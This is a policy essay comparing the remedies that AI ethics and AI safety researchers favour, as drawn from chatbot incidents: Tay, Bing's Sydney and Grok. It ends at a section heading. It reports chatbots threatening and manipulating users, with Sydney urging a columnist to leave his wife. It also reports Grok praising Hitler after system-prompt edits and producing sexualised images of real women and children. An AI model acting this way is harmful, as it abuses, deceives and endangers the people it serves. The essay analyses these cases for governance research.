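# Policy remedies that AI ethics and AI safety researchers drew from the same chatbot incidents

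## The two research communities and the remedies they favour

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping research communities that study how artificial intelligence can harm people and what companies and governments should do about it. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms that AI systems and their makers cause now, such as discrimination, abuse, deception and exploited labour, while AI safety researchers mainly try to prevent severe harm from increasingly capable AI, including harm that could result if people lose control of it. Both communities include advocates as well as academics.

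Since 2016 a handful of chatbots have misbehaved in public so badly that their makers had to explain, restrict or withdraw them. Both research communities have cited these incidents as reasons for new rules, but they have mostly asked for different ones. AI ethics researchers have tended to favour liability, audits, documentation of training data and enforcement of existing law. AI safety researchers have tended to favour testing before release, licences for the most capable models and oversight of computing power.

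### The main incidents

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Users goaded it into posting Nazi slogans, and Microsoft took it down within a day. In February 2023 the company added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which gave its name as Sydney in some conversations. In a long exchange with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it produced declarations of love and messages urging Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft restricted this chatbot but kept it running. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributed the difference to money, because ChatGPT had become a hit in between and Microsoft had a stake in its maker, OpenAI. His explanation is a guess about Microsoft's motive.

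The later incidents involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler. From late December 2025 into January 2026, users had it turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images.

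### Where the communities came from

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) traces the field to research that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. One study found that a deployed health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. These researchers hold that harm arises from how people build and use a system in a particular setting, and that examining the model alone will miss much of it. When something goes wrong, they look for the institution responsible.

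AI safety began further from any product than AI ethics did. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts the field's history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines came to exceed human intelligence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a list of engineering problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted, and how people can supervise a system when checking all of its work is impractical. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, brought in funding and recruits. In July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the central question to the US Senate, asking how people "maintain power, forever" over entities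 that will become more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

These histories help to explain why the same chatbot failure can lead to different proposals. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers diagnose it as the product of a social and technical system that repeats old injustices. If the safety diagnosis is right, a chatbot that threatens or flatters its users is a sign that developers cannot yet control what they build, so it is natural to intervene before release. The ethics diagnosis implies that a company has sold something harmful and should be held accountable for it.

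Several institutes carry the ethics agenda into policy. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, takes no corporate donations. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI. Data & Society, founded by the researcher danah boyd, studies the social and economic effects of data-driven technology and aims to inform policy "from the ground up", according to its *About Us* page. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) grew out of a dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led the company's Ethical AI team. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020, after managers had asked for the retraction of a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots.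 Gebru launched DAIR a year later with money from four foundations, and DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presents independence from big technology companies as the institute's purpose.

On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. Its *Our mission* describes the institute's purpose as steering transformative technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", which include nuclear war as well as AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) focuses more on research. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its researchers study how governments might regulate AI developers and how decisions about access to computing power shape what gets built. The Center for AI Safety organised a much-discussed 2023 statement that compared the risk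 of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The safety community also includes government institutes that test new models and teams inside AI companies.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the ethics researchers Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued that talk of extinction draws regulators away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography, and that companies benefit from the diversion. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), who leans towards the safety side, replied that nobody has shown such a diversion. Häggström cited an early study in which attention to AI ethics rose during 2023, while extinction was in the headlines, but conceded that neither this study nor a related experiment settled the matter.

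Safety research has become the larger field, at least at academic conferences. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they narrowly outnumbered the 1,213 ethics papers. Very few papers in either field concern the remedies that the two communities are known for in politics. Over the six years, Silva counted 178 ethics papers mainly about auditing and 93 about documentation and transparency, compared with 11 safety papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities and 21 on policy and governance. The safety counts are probably low, since Silva defined the field narrowly and much safety work appears outside conferences. Even so, testimony, open letters and institute reports are probably better places to look for the policy proposals.

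### Why the labels are rough

Marcus is the standard example of somebody who fits neither community. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI risk. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the same week, he said the immediate worry was "mediocre AI" rather than superintelligent machines. He meant unreliable software, like Bing's chatbot, that very many people use and that has growing access to other systems.

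The remedies Marcus favours are just as mixed. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (June 2023), Marcus asked for an approval process modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines, which is close to what safety researchers want. The same list included audits after release, disclosure of training data and a new liability framework, all of which ethics researchers commonly propose.

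Some institutions also work on the other community's concerns. On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute helped launch a campaign in early 2024 to ban deepfakes, which are a present harm, and GovAI supports some research on inequality and privacy. On the ethics side, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, puts accountability ahead of debates about superintelligence but says that the group takes long-term risks seriously.

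Not all research done under the name of safety concerns catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a routine engineering problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that the field should cover every attempt to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Their definition would make AI ethics largely a part of AI safety, which many ethics researchers would presumably reject.

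In 2024, Häggström advised against calling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term", because many experts already expected the decisive advances in less than ten years. That advice still holds. The two groups still differ in emphasis and seldom write papers together.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is a language model inside a product. Its maker takes decisions at four stages, and a mistake at any of them can cause an incident.

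To train a chatbot's model, the developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gets good at predicting which fragment of text comes next. Bigotry and conspiracy theories in the training data can resurface in the model's output. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the obvious countermeasure of filtering hateful or dangerous passages out of the data before training.

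Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how a trained model behaves. People write example answers for the model to imitate, or they compare pairs of its answers and the developer adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. This turns a program that continues any text into one that answers politely and refuses some requests. Hanna and Bender draw attention to the people who label toxic text for this sort of work, often for low pay and with some harm to their mental health.

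The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. It might set the chatbot's name and tone or list subjects to avoid, and users normally do not see it. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so the same model can behave quite differently from one day to the next.

Product design covers everything the company builds around the model. This includes whether replies go to one person or a public feed, how long a conversation may run, whether the chatbot can search the web or edit photographs, whether filters check its output, and whether children may use it. Two companies can put the same model into different products and have very different problems.

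The choice of remedy depends largely on which stage failed. A published list of training data, for example, would not reveal a bad instruction in the system prompt.

### The seven remedies

A remedy here is a legal or regulatory measure proposed to prevent, shorten, expose or compensate for such incidents, or worse ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems technically reliable. The four remedies that ethics researchers favour therefore tend to take effect once a product is in use, and the three that safety researchers favour tend to take effect earlier.

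Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but in many legal systems need not prove that the company was careless. The prospect of paying compensation is supposed to make companies more careful.

Enforcement of existing law means that regulators, prosecutors and courts apply current laws to AI companies. These include consumer protection, data protection and anti-discrimination law, and the criminal law on abusive images. This approach requires no new legislation, though an authority needs the powers and staff to bring a case.

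Data documentation is a published record of what a model was trained on, how the developer gathered the data, and the known limits. Researchers have designed standard forms for this. A "datasheet", which Gebru helped devise, describes a dataset. A "model card" describes a finished model, its intended uses and its test results.

An audit is an independent examination of a system or company against stated criteria. The auditor might check whether a chatbot treats speakers of different dialects alike, or whether the company followed its own rules on abuse. An auditor who can read internal records will see more than one who can only type questions into the public product.

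Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before release. Testers might check whether it will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. In "red-teaming", they pose as ill-intentioned users and try to make it misbehave. The main difference from an audit is that the developer can run the tests itself. In testimony that TIME published, Marcus called for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, as in a clinical trial. A law that requires testing may or may not include a power to block the release of a model that does badly.

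Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. In May 2023, in remarks to the Senate that PBS broadcast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The word causes some confusion. Marcus asked for "licensing and watermarking" of AI systems a month later, but the stated purpose was to trace a harmful output to the company liable for it.

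Compute oversight means that a government monitors or limits the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train and run models. Engineers count training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion fragments would thus need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A law can set a compute threshold, above which duties such as testing or reporting begin. This approach is appealing because large clusters of chips are easier to find and count than dangerous abilities are. However, compute is only an indirect measure of those abilities, and an even weaker guide to how a company will instruct or package its chatbot.

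Someone who proposes one of these measures after a scandal is usually claiming both that the incident was bad and that the measure addresses it. The first claim is often easy to accept, but the second has to be checked for each incident and remedy, because a sensible measure can have little to do with the incident that made it popular.

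## What went wrong in Sydney and in Grok

Screenshots and archived posts show what these chatbots produced, and few people dispute it. Why they produced it is harder to establish, because the companies hold the logs, instructions and training records, and outsiders mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish. The chatbots' own explanations are not evidence of the cause, because a chatbot normally has no record of what its maker changed. For example, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that on the evening of 8 July 2025, Grok attributed its praise of Hitler that day to "an earlier model iteration".

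Tay is the oldest of the incidents and the easiest to explain. In 2016 Microsoft called the bot a "machine learning project" and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Tay was soon posting racial slurs and calling feminism a "cancer", according to Semafor. The users behaved badly, but Microsoft had built a bot that picked up language from strangers and repeated it in public. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in the month of Sydney's release that after Tay the company had to solve such problems to avoid repeating its mistakes.

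### Sydney

Microsoft began testing the new Bing with a limited number of people on 7 February 2023. Hostile conversations soon appeared online. By 15 February, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) had quoted the chatbot in the headline of *Bing*: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, whose story is quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2023), the chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder.

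Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told *60 Minutes* that the chatbot "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation that Microsoft had not anticipated, and that engineers fixed the problem within 24 hours (CBS News, *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). Part of the fix was a limit of five messages per chat and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice-president for search, wrote that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

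The fix seems to have worked. Lesley Stahl, the interviewer, who had tried the chatbot before and after the change, complained that it was no longer fun. But the chatbot had also begun to decline questions about its feelings or Sydney, so the improvement does not prove that conversation length was the cause.

Smith's claim that Microsoft could not have anticipated the problem is weaker. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the release and a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. The replies pasted into the complaint include "You are irrelevant and doomed" and a taunt that nobody would believe a report of its behaviour. The user did not blame the length of the chat, and said the rudeness began with a comparison to a robot named Sofia. Mollman could not verify the exchange independently but noted that it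 closely resembles what Roose and others saw in February. Semafor reports that another forum user wrote that the bot should be removed or "fixed completely", and that the Microsoft representative who replied did not seem to know which product they meant. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team had missed some cases. On this evidence alone, the failure might be no worse than poor handling of complaints, since a few forum posts are easy to overlook.

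Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious allegation in a June 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald carried. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. By his account, the board then learned that Bing was acting strangely towards users and did nothing to stop the wider release.

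Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, then reversed itself, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024). A New Yorker article of April 2026, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, supports the main points of this account. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the missed safety review "just was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft has written that the joint board did review GPT-4, which could be true of the February release even if the Indian test went ahead without a review. It is still unclear whether the user who complained in November was talking to that early GPT-4 or to one of the older models that Microsoft had been testing in India since late 2020.

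Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023, updated in April) gives the fullest account of the testing. Microsoft began examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and, together with OpenAI, red-teamed the model with no added safeguards. A team of experts then red-teamed the Bing product before the preview. Microsoft also automated part of the testing. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that could turn harmful, a program simulated the user in those conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 graded the results using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use.

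Microsoft tested the product with some ingenuity, but in describing the testing it does not mention India or say how long the simulated conversations ran. The company writes that it learned during the preview that very long chats drift from the intended tone.

Microsoft also did not disclose how the model had been fine-tuned. This matters because ChatGPT, which came from the same supplier and used similar technology, tended not to behave this way. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus reviewed four possible explanations from Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have used a new model with no guardrails, removed a filter that was too annoying in a search engine, turned the filter off deliberately to see what testers would find, or relied on the system prompt instead. Marcus added a fifth possibility, that fine-tuning made for an older model had failed on a newer one. The writer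 Gwern Branwen, whom Willison quotes, guessed that OpenAI had been unwilling to share the human feedback it used to fine-tune ChatGPT. Later press accounts conflict on whether Sydney had been trained on human feedback at all.

The decision to release is somewhat better documented. IBTimes UK relayed a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching an unfinished product. Business Standard, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defending public testing that February: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." But Microsoft kept the first group of testers small, which limited how many people encountered Sydney before the fix.

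### Grok's instructions

Grok's failures in 2025 began with edits to its system prompt. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

In mid-May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation fits the remarks, which appeared suddenly, across unrelated subjects and always on one theme. One would expect that pattern from an inserted instruction, and a fault in training would be unlikely to produce it. However, xAI did not name the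 person, and Musk was promoting the same unfounded claim at around that time. The statement also does not clearly explain another reply from those days, in which Grok called itself "skeptical" that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. These precautions did not prevent the next episode. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI itself updated the published prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept appearing in extreme activism, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler".

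Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. Grok's account on X later posted a more technical explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 12 July. Staff had tried removing parts of Grok's instructions to find which ones caused the bad replies, and had identified three lines. These instructed Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct; to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering; and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to the statement, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. xAI said the lines had been live for 16 hours.

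This is the best causal evidence in any company statement about these incidents. Removing a line and asking the question again is an experiment, though only xAI could run it. But the three lines cannot account for everything. MSNBC's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* (2025) describes a thread from the preceding weekend in which Grok agreed that a particular group was injecting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and named Jewish executives. A 16-hour window that includes the 8 July posts does not reach back to that weekend. Either the published changes were enough to produce this milder antisemitism, or xAI had altered something else.

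MSNBC also cites an NBC News finding that, before the update, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. This suggests that the update, rather than the original training, was the immediate cause. Training may still have made Grok's behaviour easy to change. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site where Czopek writes, said that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories, and that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. It is unclear whether the same three lines would have led a model with different training to praise Hitler.

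### The image editor

The next Grok episode began on 29 December 2025, when X gave users a way to alter real photographs, according to an Independent report that Newswav carried. People could ask Grok's public account to undress somebody in a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

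To estimate how many of the images were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and the other to judge sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This scales up to about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies roughly 23,000 in all. With so few cases in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

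The two totals differ partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women. It also counted images of anyone in revealing swimwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would have qualified. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented. Even so, both totals far exceed the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

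X restricted the feature in steps. Fortune (2026) reported that by 6 January Britain's top technology official was demanding urgent action and the European Commission had denounced Grok. On 8 January (9 January according to the Independent), X limited image creation to paying users, which cut the volume significantly. On 14 January X added technical limits on undressing real people. Grok then mostly stopped putting people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app was reportedly still undressing people more than a week later.

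Users wrote the requests, and some of them committed crimes. xAI has emphasised this, most forcefully in a lawsuit it brought against one user in July 2026. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the company pointed to terms of service that forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year. But Musk had helped spread the craze, answering "perfect" to one such picture of himself before warning that people who made illegal images would face consequences. xAI did not respond to questions from Conger and colleagues. It remains unclear who decided to put the editor on a public feed and what tests came first.

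### Which stage failed

A chatbot incident can result from a failure at any of the four stages at which a company shapes the chatbot, from the decision to release it, or from the conduct of its users. Here, a stage failed if acting differently there would probably have prevented the incident or made it much smaller. Several stages can fail in the same incident.

The three lines behind Grok's July posts were in the system prompt, not the training data, so a duty to test and log every change to the prompt would address the fault more directly than a published record of the training data. The posts are especially easy to misread because they looked like the worst of X, and Grok had learned partly from X. Testing and logging would not be enough if training had made Grok unusually easy to provoke, because that weakness would still be there the next time somebody edited the prompt carelessly.

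Blaming only the users of Grok's image editor leads to prosecutions, which are appropriate for people who broke the law but would have left the feature in place. Blaming the model's capabilities leads towards controls on powerful models. But Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, pointed out that "nudifying" tools already existed and that none was as easy to use as Grok or part of a large platform. X substantially reduced the number of nudified images just by changing who could use the feature, which is good evidence that the main fault lay in product design.

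The cause of Sydney's failure is the easiest to get wrong. If Smith is right, an unusual two-hour conversation exposed a quirk that nobody could have foreseen, and limiting the length of conversations was a sufficient remedy. If the model lacked proper fine-tuning, stricter tests before release might have caught the defect. But if Microsoft already had warnings from India and went ahead regardless, the same managers could have missed or ignored warnings from further tests too, and somebody would have needed the power to stop the release. The Indian complaints make Smith's version hard to accept in full, but they do not establish how much the people who approved the release knew.

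In the table, confidence is high where the public evidence would be hard to explain any other way, medium where the evidence is indirect or contested, and low where the assignment is an informed guess.

| Incident | Stage that failed | Confidence | Main reason for the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Product design | High | The bot picked up language from strangers and repeated it publicly |
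| Tay, 2016 | User conduct | High | Users deliberately goaded it |
| Sydney, 2023 | Fine-tuning | Low | ChatGPT behaved better, but Microsoft did not disclose how the model was fine-tuned |
| Sydney, 2023 | Product design | Medium | Conversations could run for hours, and shorter ones came with better behaviour |
| Sydney, 2023 | Release decision | Medium | Similar complaints from India came eleven weeks earlier |
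| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | High | xAI admitted the edit, and the sudden fixation on one topic fits it |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt | High | xAI's experiments pointed to three lines, and replies had changed after an update |
| Grok, July 2025 | Training data | Low | Grok learned partly from X posts, but nobody has isolated their effect |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Product design | High | The editor worked on real people's photographs and posted the results publicly |
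| Grok images, 2025–26 | User conduct | High | Users requested the images |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Release decision | Medium | The misuse was easy to foresee, but xAI's tests and reasoning are unknown |

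## What a single incident can prove about a remedy

A chatbot failure can support a remedy directly or indirectly. The support is direct if the remedy would have prevented, shortened, exposed or compensated for that failure, and indirect if the failure is evidence of a wider weakness that the remedy addresses. Someone who cites Grok's altered photographs to argue for a right to compensation is claiming direct support. Someone who cites Sydney to argue for licensing much stronger models is usually claiming indirect support, since few people think licensing is necessary to stop a search engine from insulting its users.

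### Direct support

Four questions test a claim of direct support. They assume that the remedy had been in force in the form its supporters propose.

1. Would it have applied to this company and this system at the time?
2. Would it have acted on the stage that failed?
3. Would it have prevented, shortened, exposed or compensated for the incident?
4. Would a cheaper measure have done the same?

Suppose a rule required a second employee to approve every change to a public chatbot's system prompt. Grok's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025 came from its system prompt, and if xAI's account of an unauthorised edit is true, the rule would probably have prevented them with little effort. The rule would also have applied in July, when Grok praised Hitler. But this time xAI itself had updated the prompt, and a second employee would presumably have approved a change that the company wanted. (xAI had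 promised a review of this sort after May.) The May incident therefore supports the rule directly and the July incident hardly does, although the two look like parts of the same scandal.

Checking whether a remedy would have applied to an incident rules out more proposals than one might expect. OpenAI made the model behind Sydney, but Microsoft made the product and chose to release it, so a duty that fell only on model developers might not have applied to Microsoft. A duty that began at public release might not have covered the quiet trial in India.

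A remedy needs only one of the four effects, but its supporters should specify which. Compensation would help a woman whose photograph Grok had altered, but it wouldn't stop the next user from having Grok alter another. A duty to publish an account of the failure might have exposed the cause of Sydney's behaviour without preventing its insults.

It matters whether a simpler measure would have worked, because companies ended or reduced several of these incidents with simple steps, such as Microsoft's limit on the length of chats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the concern that some types of incident may persist even though established technical practice could prevent them. Such an incident is poor support for an elaborate new regime, but it may still justify a law requiring companies to take the simple step, since Microsoft and xAI did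 so only after the damage was public.

All these answers are only as firm as the account of what went wrong. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind Sydney's behaviour. Public incident databases do not fill such gaps. They lack activity logs and system details, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which gives the example of a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were recorded as "distributional bias". That label is too broad to help anyone choose a remedy. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, has tried to get explanations from the companies involved, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a company response of any kind.

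### Indirect support

For indirect support, the question is how much an incident should change somebody's mind about a weakness that goes beyond it. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the incident if the weakness exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the weakness does not exist. To update a belief, one expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

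odds after the incident = odds before the incident × likelihood ratio

Suppose current training methods are either bound to fail on stronger systems or adequate when developers use them with care. Suppose also that Sydney's behaviour had a probability of 0.9 if the methods are bound to fail and 0.6 if they are adequate. All numbers here are illustrative. The second figure is high because Microsoft was in a hurry, and a careless company can produce a badly behaved chatbot even with adequate methods. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who had given the first possibility a 20% chance started with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which convert to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

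So Sydney should have made this person somewhat more worried, but not convinced. A chatbot that threatens users is what one would expect if AI were hard to control, but if one would expect much the same from a rushed product, the incident does little to separate the two explanations. People tend to forget this second probability and consider only the first.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases, again with illustrative numbers and a starting belief of 20%.

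| Claim and evidence | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods are bound to fail on stronger systems; Sydney as it happened | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The same claim; Sydney, had Microsoft fine-tuned it thoroughly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| The same claim; Grok in May 2025 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 20% |
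| Competition makes companies release chatbots too early; Sydney as it happened | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 56% |

Sydney is much better evidence about haste than about the limits of training. Learning how carefully Microsoft had fine-tuned the model could matter more than the incident itself. Grok's remarks about South Africa provide almost no evidence about whether training methods work, because the model seems to have done roughly what somebody had instructed it to do.

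It also matters how a chatbot came to misbehave. Zvi's *AI #1*, a roundup from February 2023, recounts that the *New York Times* conversation turned darker after Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self". A lurid reply to that question is fairly likely whatever one believes about training. Another user only asked where a film was showing and ended up in an argument about what year it was, which is less dramatic but better evidence of a fault.

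The exact percentages above are not reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe as "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the percentages above have no better basis. The arithmetic still helps show which facts would change the answer.

### What safety writers made of Sydney

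In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected some of the chatbot's worst conversations. He was mainly surprised by how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, given that ChatGPT behaved better. He then raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing might run on a newer, larger model, and that such failures might be harder to remove from more capable models.

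If he was right, greater care by companies would not be enough, because the difficulty would grow as models got larger. That would be a reason to require a regulator's permission before anyone trains a much larger model, and to use computing power as a warning sign. But Sydney is weak evidence. Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft had trained it on human feedback, and if it had not, Sydney is not evidence that such training fails on large models. Controlled experiments are a better test. AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast episode, discusses Hubinger's later work at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers deliberately create misbehaving models and test whether they can remove the misbehaviour.

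In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered "yes and no" to whether Bing's chatbot, Sydney, was a first sign of the dangers he had written about. On the "no" side, he guessed that Sydney was acting out a kind of story it had seen in training, that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, and that this might be simple to fix. On the "yes" side, he wrote that nobody could explain the behaviour and that companies were racing to build larger systems they did not understand. He expected Bing to become less strange, and worried that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance".

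This reading favours rules that make companies find out and disclose why a model misbehaves, and it counts against accepting a quick fix as proof of safety. It only weakly supports stopping anyone from building larger models. Karnofsky's point about ignorance still holds, since the cause of Sydney's behaviour remains in dispute. However, Microsoft knew how it had fine-tuned the model and did not tell the public. A disclosure rule could remove that part of the ignorance without any advance in science.

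80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, was the least alarmed. Its *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* argues that the dangerous kind of misalignment requires a system that has goals and plans how to achieve them, and that Bing probably had no goals in that sense. The article compares Bing's release to that of a buggy video game. It treats Bing as a little evidence about how careful large companies are, and as a sign that competition may push them to deploy systems that aren't ready.

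If that is correct, the Sydney incident supports any remedy that makes companies more careful, whether that is compulsory testing or liability, which is an ethics remedy. It would support licensing only if companies were likely to be just as careless with dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours guessed that they would be more careful, because the incentive to take care grows with the danger. The later allegation that Microsoft skipped a safety review in India counts against this guess. (Jacob Hilton, who recalled the missed review, is the brother of the 80,000 Hours writer, as the article discloses.) One skipped review of a model that was not very dangerous does not establish how companies would treat a dangerous one, but it does suggest that commercial pressure can lead them to skip safety procedures.

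### How incident evidence misleads

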